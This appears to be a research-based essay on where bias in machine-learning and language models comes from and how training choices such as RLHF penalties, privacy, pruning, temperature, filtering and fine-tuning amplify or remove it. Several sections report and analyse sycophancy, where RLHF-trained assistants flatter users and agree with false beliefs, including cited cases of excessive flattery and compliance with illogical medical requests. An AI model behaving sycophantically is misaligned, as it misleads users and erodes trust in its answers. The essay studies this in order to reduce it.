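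Several theoretical papers from 2026 make this more precise, all for models much simpler than a language model. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) split a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In their main case, the student's error is the error it would have made with perfect labels plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. The part it can't represent has no effect on the student's error. They construct two sets of teachers that are equally accurate on average, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, so choosing labellers by accuracy alone could lead to a bad choice.

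Under favourable conditions the filtering can be very effective. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in one simple kind of network the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. But the student can't filter out gaps in what the teacher can represent. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), these gaps limit the student, which discards things it could otherwise have learned as it is trained to match the teacher.

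Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) are even more pessimistic in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, much as the selection view does, and assume that training changes how much weight each concept gets. Even if the student rewrites the teacher's labels using its own knowledge, some weight generally stays on the wrong concepts, and more labels don't remove the resulting error.

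### When the teacher has seen too few of one group

None of this shows how a student's gains are distributed between groups, which Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. But it will tend to misclassify cows on sand, the minority group here, if it has seen few of them.

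Their theory uses two datasets. The teacher learns from the first, where the labels are correct apart from random noise and the minority's share of examples is a. It then labels the second for the student, where the minority's share is b. The error due to the background is proportional to (½ − a)² for the teacher and (b − a)² for the student, assuming that the second dataset is very large, that teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, and that the test contains both groups in equal numbers.

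If the two shares match, the student's background error disappears. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that the student always beats the teacher when the shares match and there are enough teacher-labelled examples. The student's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference between the shares. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the student's background error is nine times the teacher's, and if the groups are different enough, the student does worse overall however many labels it gets.

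Surprisingly, if the teacher learned from unbalanced data, balancing the student's data makes the student worse. The researchers found this in experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets, including one in which age was correlated with gender. This is probably because a teacher that has seen few minority examples labels them badly, so a balanced dataset gives the student more of the teacher's worst labels.

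As a remedy, they train the student in the usual way, keep the examples about which it is most confident, and train it again on those with the loss

(1 − s^q) / q,

where s is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The ordinary logarithmic loss grows without limit as s approaches zero, which puts heavy pressure on a student that confidently disagrees with its teacher. This loss never exceeds 1/q, so the student can hold out against a bad label. The method needs no information about who belongs to which group.

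Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by between 4% and 12% on average depending on the dataset. Accuracy for the worst-performing group improved by an average of 21% on a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, and by 4% and 8% on the two other datasets where the researchers could measure it. Some of the benefit came from discarding minority examples. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, keeping only the confident examples removed a disproportionate share of the minority, which brought the minority's share of the student's data (b) back towards its share of the teacher's (a). An employer who used this method on job applications might get a more accurate model by leaving out many applicants from the groups it has the least data on.

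The teacher in these results was trained on too little data from one group, which isn't the same as being prejudiced against it. The results also come from image models in which only the final layer was trained, so they may not apply to language models in which all the weights are trained.

### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

In all of these experiments, the teacher was a model. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results look better than they should. In their experiments, larger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because nothing in their training required them to learn how small models go wrong. Human mistakes may be easier for large models to copy, since people wrote their training data.

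A reviewer's prejudice against group B is very easy to predict. If Resnik is right about what pretraining picks up, a language model will already represent that prejudice before it sees any hiring decisions. By the reasoning above, it should filter out the reviewers' slips of attention and keep their prejudices. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used prejudiced human labels, but it suggests a better version of the old rule: a model tends to copy the mistakes it can predict.

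Burns and colleagues also tried making the teacher's mistakes as easy to predict as possible. They added the teacher's label to every question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and then asked for the student's own answer. During training, the student could always match the label by agreeing with that sentence. It learned to do so, and the share of the performance gap it recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

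### When the label is approval

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to go along with what a user believes, even if the belief is false or unwise. Developers don't intend to train it, but in RLHF the label records whether a rater preferred an answer, so approval stands in for quality as cost stood in for medical need. A rater may prefer an answer because it is right, because it is supportive, or because it matches the rater's own opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer answers that fit the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

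A slight preference of this kind can grow during training. Suppose a user says something false, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that raters comparing the two answers choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference accurately will score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/β), where β is again the strength of the tether. The model ends up agreeing 39% of the time if β is 1, and 96% of the time if β is 0.1.

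Although the reward model in this example copied its labels accurately, the assistant greatly exaggerated the preference in them. The same thing happened when the employer filled 500 places from the top of a ranking. In both cases, a small difference in scores determines nearly the whole outcome when people or a training algorithm select hard for the highest score.

The raters' preference doesn't always have this effect. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has little to amplify. Strong objections also count for more than mild approval, because the reward depends on log-odds. If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 98 to 2 in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly against agreement.

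Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The correct answers scored higher on the rest, so training on approval does not teach only flattery.

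The scores also predicted the effects of optimization. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. Commercial assistants learn from other reward models, for which the proportions may be different.

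Large language models have certainly had problems with sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

The choice of rater may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief is likely to reward answers that agree with it. When a company collects comparisons from its own users, they usually judge answers to their own questions. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, but a developer could do so by having independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

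Developers could also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from any answer that endorses a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but developers would need to detect agreement reliably, which can be hard when users only imply what they think. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference, and the model would again agree with the false statement 30% of the time, as it did before anyone rated its answers.

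## Does bias enter only through the data, and does fixing the data remove it?

Two developers who train classifiers on the same examples can get models that differ in bias if they make different choices elsewhere. By 2021, when Hooker argued against the idea that bias enters only through the data, researchers had already found several cases of this. Most came from choices developers make for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as saving memory or protecting privacy.

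### Compression, early stopping and privacy

Developers often shrink a network to run on a phone. One method is pruning, which sets most of its weights to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities and pruned up to 99% of the weights. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the classifiers wrongly labeled men blond rose by half, while the rate for women rose by 6%. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs, compared with 14% for blond women. The researchers concluded that compression sacrifices rare features to preserve overall accuracy.

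Their figures are less one-sided than this conclusion. Pruning raised the false alarm rate for men by half, but only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. Missed blonds were far more common, and that error rate rose more for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). So pruning did shift errors between groups in a way that overall accuracy concealed, but which group it hurt more depends on the type of error and on whether one compares ratios or percentage points. The degree of compression matters too. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which examined networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed, reports a notable increase in unfairness between groups for some attributes at 95% and above.

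The length of training can have a similar effect. Hooker cites evidence that networks learn rare and difficult examples late, so a developer who stops early loses accuracy mainly on those. In the weak-to-strong experiments, stopping early kept student models from copying their teachers' errors, but it can also keep a model from learning correct labels for unusual people.

Privacy protection is the clearest example. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. If two datasets differ in a single example, the probability of any given outcome of training on one must be at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus a tiny allowance. With ε = 2, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 7.4 at most. Developers do this by altering the ordinary training step. They compute each example's gradient, the change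 to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. They shorten ("clip") any gradient above a set length and add random noise to the total.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in a training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary classifier still recognized 97% of the 8s, compared with 99% of the 2s. A classifier trained with differential privacy recognized 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

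Accuracy on the 8s fell partly because clipping shrank their gradients more than those of common digits. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the classifier depended heavily on each one. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for common digits were below 3. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore cuts the influence of an 8 roughly twelvefold and that of a common digit less than threefold. With clipping alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, and the noise caused the rest of the fall.

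Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more consequential tasks. Private training reduced gender-classification accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and sentiment-classification accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for those in standard English. Rarity did not fully explain the pattern, because a private classifier of wildlife photographs performed well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare. Private training can also harm a small group within a common class. Google's PAIR research group gives the example of a handwritten 1 that slants to the left. It is inherently no harder to recognize than any other 1, but a private model may miss it because few people write it that way.

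With thousands of 8s in the training set, the private classifier would have had much less trouble, so someone who holds the reproduction view could reply that all these harms begin with a shortage of data. But the ordinary classifier had the same 500 examples and did nearly as well on 8s as on 2s. The shortage and the training method caused the harm together, and a developer could have reduced it by changing either one. Hooker takes the same position and does not tell developers to ignore the data.

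### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a system that names the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but 16% of the cooks in the system's predictions for new photographs.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the person's sex is obvious in half the photographs, and the system gets all of those right. In the other half, it can only guess from the activity. "Woman" is the right answer for two-thirds of these, so a system that always gives the most likely answer will guess "woman" every time. The predicted share of men then falls from 33% to about 16%. A system that guessed "man" for a third of the unclear photographs would preserve the proportions but make more mistakes.

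The effect was smaller on average than it was for cooking. Across 212 activities, the imbalance grew by an average of five percentage points, and just under half showed any increase. But heavily skewed activities tended to become even more skewed. For example, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training photographs and 100% in the predictions.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the exaggeration without changing the data or retraining the system. They adjusted its predictions as a batch, so that the proportion of men in each activity stayed within five points of the training data where possible. This removed about 40% of the average increase, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method aimed only to restore the training data's proportions, in which two-thirds of the cooks were women.

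The same choice arises each time a language model produces a word. A setting called temperature, T, raises the odds between any two words to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities. At 0.5, odds of two to one become four to one. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, as Zhao's system does. An operator can therefore make a model's output more or less stereotyped by changing the temperature, without changing any data.

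### Does private training make language models more biased?

The findings about privacy might suggest that a language model pretrained with differential privacy would be more biased than an ordinary one. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested this in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* by comparing the base model VaultGemma-1B with two ordinary Google base models, one the same size and one twice as large. They believed VaultGemma-1B was the only publicly available language model pretrained with differential privacy.

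VaultGemma, the private model, was less biased than the other two on tests that compare the probabilities of two sentences. One test pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with a nearly identical sentence that doesn't. VaultGemma gave the stereotype the higher probability 58% of the time, and the others did so 63% and 64% of the time. A neutral score would be 50%. Another test requires knowledge of the world to link a pronoun to one of two occupations. VaultGemma favored the stereotypical link 50% of the time, compared with 59% and 62% for the others. When grammar alone settled the answer, the three models scored about the same.

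This advantage did not carry over reliably to other tasks. When the models continued a piece of text, VaultGemma showed the smallest difference in regard for the groups in three of four comparisons, but it did worse on some measures of sentiment. When the models predicted incomes or answered multiple-choice questions, they mostly performed so close to chance that the fairness scores meant little, because a model that guesses at random will look fair.

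Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training stopped the model from memorizing frequent associations between groups and stereotypes. But private training limits the influence of single examples, so a stereotype repeated in many documents should survive better than a rare one. Perhaps the private model learned all associations less well, since it was also slightly worse at preferring a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. Testing only one private model can't separate these explanations or rule out the effects of other differences between the models.

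The results don't contradict the earlier ones about classifiers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy on rare groups, while Tenorio and colleagues mostly measured a preference for stereotypes, and a model could easily be inaccurate on rare groups without preferring stereotypes. The 2026 study included no test of how well VaultGemma understood African-American English. Private fine-tuning may also have a different effect from private pretraining. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which private fine-tuning made models' output more stereotyped because it reduced the influence of examples that went against the stereotype.

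### How RLHF magnifies a small preference

Alignment training can also magnify an imbalance, as the sycophancy example showed. The formula used there follows from the training objective. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the first sum is the average reward, the second measures the drift from the starting model, and β is again the strength of the tether.

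At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This is only possible if r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

So the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β), and only the reward gap between two answers affects their odds.

Suppose raters slightly prefer A to B, choosing it 52.5% of the time. A reward model that learns this correctly will score A higher by log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A for several values of β and several starting points.

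| β | Starting model gives A 20% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 52.5% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Every cell uses the same judgements from the same raters, but only one reproduces the raters' split. A strong tether to the starting model makes the result depend mostly on that model, while a weak one turns a slight majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the trained model.

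Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made this argument in general form in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the trained model is guaranteed to match the raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. Suppose β is 1 and 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. A starting model that names apples 79% of the time will name them 90% of the time after training. This mismatch remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting better comparisons would not remove it. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to eliminate the other answer, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

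The formula has the same shape as Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends reading it that way. β then determines how much the evidence counts. With β = 0.05, the raters' slight preference has the same effect as 20 independent pieces of evidence, each favouring A by the same small margin. This also connects RLHF with Zhao's cooks, because if the starting model is evenly split, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, just as a low temperature raises a model's odds to the power 1/T.

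This amplification can be useful. If A is the right answer to a sum and B is wrong, a developer would want raters who are right 52.5% of the time to produce a model that is right 88% of the time. Similarly, a pass mark of 0.5 removed the careless reviewers' mistakes from the hiring screener. But the training algorithm doesn't distinguish disagreements about taste or politics from raters' carelessness, or errors in the reward model from real preferences. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward learned from data always contains some error. An error of 0.1 in A's favour would produce the same table.

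Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a bonus for variety, chosen so that a perfectly trained model would match the reward model's preferences exactly. Using the bonus alone failed badly. The reward model had learned to judge sensible answers, but almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the bonus rewarded the model for producing some of that nonsense. One small model's text became hundreds of times less predictable than ordinary output. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept a penalty for the rest. In two small models, this version reduced the distance from the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

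### When training departs from the formula

The formula describes an ideal solution, which real training can fall short of or overshoot. A developer who stops training early, as OpenAI appears to have done according to Xiao and colleagues, gets only part of the magnification. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

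Published values of β are often small. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, describes 0.04 as a "substantially larger" setting than its usual one. With β at 0.04, a reward gap of 0.1 would turn an even split into 92% to 8%. The comparison is rough because mathematical training generally rewards correct answers rather than preferred ones.

The formula preserves the starting model's odds between two equally good answers, but in mathematical training, models often lose one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that models routinely settle on a small subset of equally good solutions, and attributes this to the goal of maximizing average reward, not just to weak penalties or a lack of exploration. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that, without a penalty,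 variety keeps falling throughout training.

A model may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with very simple models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Training made almost all of their output valid, but its variety fell towards zero. All eight starting models ended up further from the ideal than other models of the same kind could have been.

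Even the ideal solution can be narrow. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that with a weak penalty, both of the usual measures of drift tend to specify a solution concentrated on few answers, so switching measures may not help as many researchers had assumed. In such cases, the narrowness comes from the objective the developer set rather than from a fault in the training algorithm.

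Strengthening the penalty preserves variety, but sometimes the model solves far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. On a meal-planning task, models trained with a strong penalty (β = 0.3) kept far more variety than those trained with replay, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, models trained with the same penalty solved 21% of the problems, compared with 82% for replay. The starting model's answers were already varied on the meal-planning task, so staying close to that model did no harm there.

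Most of these experiments measured the variety of correct solutions, so they don't show whether minority opinions disappear in the same way. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often give over 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion on a question. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, also says that preference collapse disproportionately affects groups that are underrepresented in the preference data. We would expect this from the formula, since a group that is outnumbered among the raters will lose most of the close votes.

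### Where adding data helps

Fixing the data often does fix the bias when the problem is too few examples of some groups. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Hooker notes that collections of faces for this kind of work consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so they could not prove that a shortage of darker-skinned faces caused the errors, but it is the obvious explanation, and it suggests adding more of those faces to the data.

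Thin coverage is harder to recognize in a language model because the missing material may be a way of writing. Most tests of bias use fluent English, although most English speakers learned it as a second language. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) inserted common learner mistakes in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling into three standard tests, then gave the original and altered versions to five open models.

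One of the tests asks which of two people a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" must be the housekeeper, although the stereotype suggests the carpenter. The researchers measured bias as a model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict it. As they added mistakes, this difference grew in all five models. At a 30% error rate, the accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 95% to 90% on sentences that fit the stereotype and from 79% to 68% on those that contradicted it, so its bias score rose from 16 to 22 points.

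The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence had no mistakes, the Mistral model worked out the answer from the sentence's structure. When it had mistakes, the model usually chose the carpenter and explained that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. The flawed sentence was still intelligible, because the model correctly resolved a version with "her" and the same mistakes. Wrong prepositions increased the bias most, probably because they obscure who is doing what to whom.

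The increases in bias were smaller at the error rates typical of learners, who make mistakes in 10% to 20% of their words. The effects were also weaker and less consistent for race and religion than for gender. In a third test, in which the models allocated benefits and opportunities, they already favoured women, and mistakes strengthened that preference in some of them. The five models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but greater size did not obviously solve the problem. The largest of three Qwen models was the least biased on correct sentences, but mistakes increased its bias by at least as much as that of the smaller two.

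Changing the training data helped. Marcuzzi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on common-sense questions with the same target answers, but one copy saw questions containing learners' mistakes. They removed every question that contained a gendered word or one of the tested occupations, so the training could not directly teach the model anything about gender. On a question-answering test, the copy trained on mistakes no longer became more biased as mistakes accumulated, and on the pronoun test its bias rose less. The training reduced the additional bias that learners would encounter, but it was not designed to remove the bias that appears with perfect English.

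The case supports the data view, but it doesn't fit the usual picture of biased data, because the missing examples weren't about women or carpenters. Counting men and women in the training text would not have revealed the problem. Adding examples can also backfire. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities*, warn that carelessly made counterfactual examples, in which developers change details such as a person's group in existing text, can reinforce stereotypes. They also argue that marginalized groups' data are often scarcer and more varied than other people's, so a model trained on equal numbers of examples may still not understand each group equally well.

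### What filters take out

Developers of language models more often fix their data by removing text. Nobody can read a trillion words, so they rely on automatic filters, which have their own biases.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined one such filter in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, had tried to protect minorities from abuse by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, many of which were not offensive.

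Trying to correct the model afterwards can have a similar effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Albert Xu and colleagues used several methods to make a language model less toxic. These made it worse at predicting text in African American English, and text that mentioned minority groups, than at predicting other text. The researchers traced the problem to the data used for the correction. In the datasets that taught the methods what toxicity is, harmless mentions of minorities and features of their dialects often coincided with the label "toxic".

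Even a filter that made none of these mistakes and removed only real abuse might not produce the best model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activations as they generated text, models that had seen a moderate amount of toxic text were less toxic than the model that had seen none. The best results came when about a tenth of the data was toxic.

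Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent toxicity. A model trained on little abusive text has no distinct representation of abuse, so trying to suppress it also affects other things. With more examples, the representation becomes more separate and easier to suppress. The selection view would suggest something similar, since a model that can't recognize a character can hardly avoid playing it.

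This result does not justify ending filtering. The models were small, the researchers tested only a few forms of correction, and the 4chan text would have made the base model worse for anyone who used it without correction. Toxic language is also easier to identify than a tendency to underrate some applicants. But the result contradicts the assumption that a cleaner dataset always leads to a better-behaved assistant. When a model will go through several stages of training, the best pretraining data depend on what the developer plans to do in the later stages.

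### Are preferences and instructions data too?

A defender of the rule could accept most of this but object that it defines data too narrowly. Raters' comparisons are data, and so are the guidelines on what raters should prefer and the system prompt an employer writes. If all of these count, a biased assistant can still be the product of biased data, even though that data didn't come from the web.

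Good evidence shows that bias can enter through rewards. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven public reward models scored the possible answers to opinion surveys with how different groups of Americans answered them. The models differed in how well their scores matched people's answers overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order for each model. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. Several models also gave the highest scores to stereotyped answers on standard tests, although the stereotypes varied from model to model. Telling the models which group to represent did not remove these biases.

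Elle's results fit the defender's reply, but they don't show where the biases came from. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so some of the biases may come from that model. If the comparisons used to train the reward model often mention race and sex but rarely disability, training has little chance to correct a prejudice against disabled people. Instructions can also cause errors. After Google tuned its Gemini image generator to show a range of people, it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

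Counting preferences and instructions as data corrects a real blind spot in the old rule, which focused on one training set because a classifier usually had only one. But bias can also enter through choices that aren't data. Even with all the data fixed, including the web text, comparisons, guidelines and prompt, a developer can turn a 52.5% preference into 73% by setting β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, to 0.1, or into 88% by setting it to 0.05. With this penalty, the result depends on the size of the gap between two rewards and on β, as well as on which reward is higher. Elle's claim that any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same result in training therefore doesn't hold when there is such a penalty.

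The rule is right that a model's biases usually start from something in its data, even if only a small imbalance. How large they become depends on the penalty, the length of training, the compression and the temperature. Fixing the data works best when it lacks something a developer can add, such as learners' English. If the raters' preferences are recorded accurately and training exaggerates them, the developer has to change the training.

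## Does bias learned in pretraining survive later training?

Many developers start from a model that somebody else pretrained. They can't change the pretraining data, but they can choose the data they fine-tune the model on. If the third rule is right and the last dataset determines what a model does, choosing that dataset carefully should be enough to remove inherited bias. Researchers first tested this on classifiers, and for a while their results seemed to contradict one another.

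### The dispute over fine-tuned classifiers

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether a bias planted in pretraining survives fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pretrained a network on the altered collection. Then they fine-tuned the network for other tasks on photographs without squares. When they added a square to a test photograph, this network was more likely to misclassify it than one pretrained without squares. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they fine-tuned only its last layer.

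They also tried to correct the bias by spreading squares evenly across classes in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer predicted the class. This worked when they fine-tuned every layer, but some of the bias remained when they fine-tuned only the last one.

More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. One network learned from photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After fine-tuning on photographs without any people, it was still highly sensitive to people in test photographs, even when the researchers had retrained every layer. Another network had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs to associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Yellow circles still skewed its answers after fine-tuning on a dataset that contained no tennis balls.

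Salman and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier computes the probability σ(w·x) from a record x and a list of weights w. For an example with label y, the gradient of the loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x,

which is a multiple of x. If some feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never moves. Imagine a hiring screener that pretraining has taught to subtract 2 from the log-odds of anyone who attended a women's college. If nobody in the fine-tuning data attended one, the −2 stays exactly where it was. The first such applicant to come along, who would otherwise have had a 50% chance, gets 12%.

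Wang and Russakovsky were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They pretrained one network to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and others to recognize things like hats. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognize one of 11 attributes. For seven of the attributes, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the others. It was more biased for the other four, though a larger fine-tuning set could remove the difference. For bags under the eyes, the worst case, that took about 4,096 images in total.

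Changing the mix of images also helped. In one experiment with a popular pretrained network, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the classifier's false alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30% in the fine-tuning data alone, the difference fell to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, it fell to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy.

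Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That explains the result for the evenly scattered squares, but not for the people or the tennis balls, which still affected predictions after the whole network had been retrained. A better explanation for those cases is that the fine-tuning data contained no evidence about whether people or tennis balls were relevant. A network can't learn from photographs without people that people are irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog, whereas photographs of women with eye bags contradict the idea that only men have them.

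### When both datasets teach the same bias

Bias in text models is difficult to trace to its source because pretraining and fine-tuning data often come from the same culture. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the pretrained model's associations between gender and occupation in some runs, added noise to the model in others, and replaced all its weights with random ones in others.

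Correcting the pretrained model hardly changed the finished classifiers' biases. However strong the correction, the occupation classifier recognized surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data predicted bias much better than anything the researchers measured in the pretrained model.

Simple changes to the fine-tuning data didn't work, although one would expect them to, given these results. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation had almost no effect. In the other task, deleting every comment that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people, reduced the bias only in models that had not been pretrained. A pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it learned this from insults on the web. But a model without pretraining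 developed the same biases from only a few such comments in its fine-tuning data.

So in the toxicity task, either dataset alone could teach the bias, and cleaning only one achieved little. This also explains why simple changes to the fine-tuning data failed even though the data predicted the bias so well. Pronoun counts measure how gendered an occupation is, but equalizing them leaves all the other gendered language in place.

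Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT, a similar model. Balancing the biographies again had no effect. But when they deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" and "she", the bias fell for every occupation. Their title overstates their findings, because in the toxicity task, deleting comments again helped only models without pretraining.

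Corrections for bias can also survive later training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin and colleagues trained a model to reduce its bias on one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further correction. Steed and colleagues cite this as evidence that correcting a model before fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks.

For classifiers, the third rule holds only under certain conditions. Later training removes an inherited bias if that training can change the relevant weights and the new data contain enough examples that contradict the bias. The second condition is hard to meet for a general-purpose assistant, because no dataset can include a counterexample to every association in a trillion words of text.

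### Swapping the instruction data

The fairest way to test whether pretraining or later training has more effect on a language model's biases would be to swap the later training data between two models and see which model's biases each ends up with. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They chose two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that ordinary fine-tuning had affected in opposite ways. On a test of whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable, scored from −1 to 1, both base models were close to zero, but after fine-tuning T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

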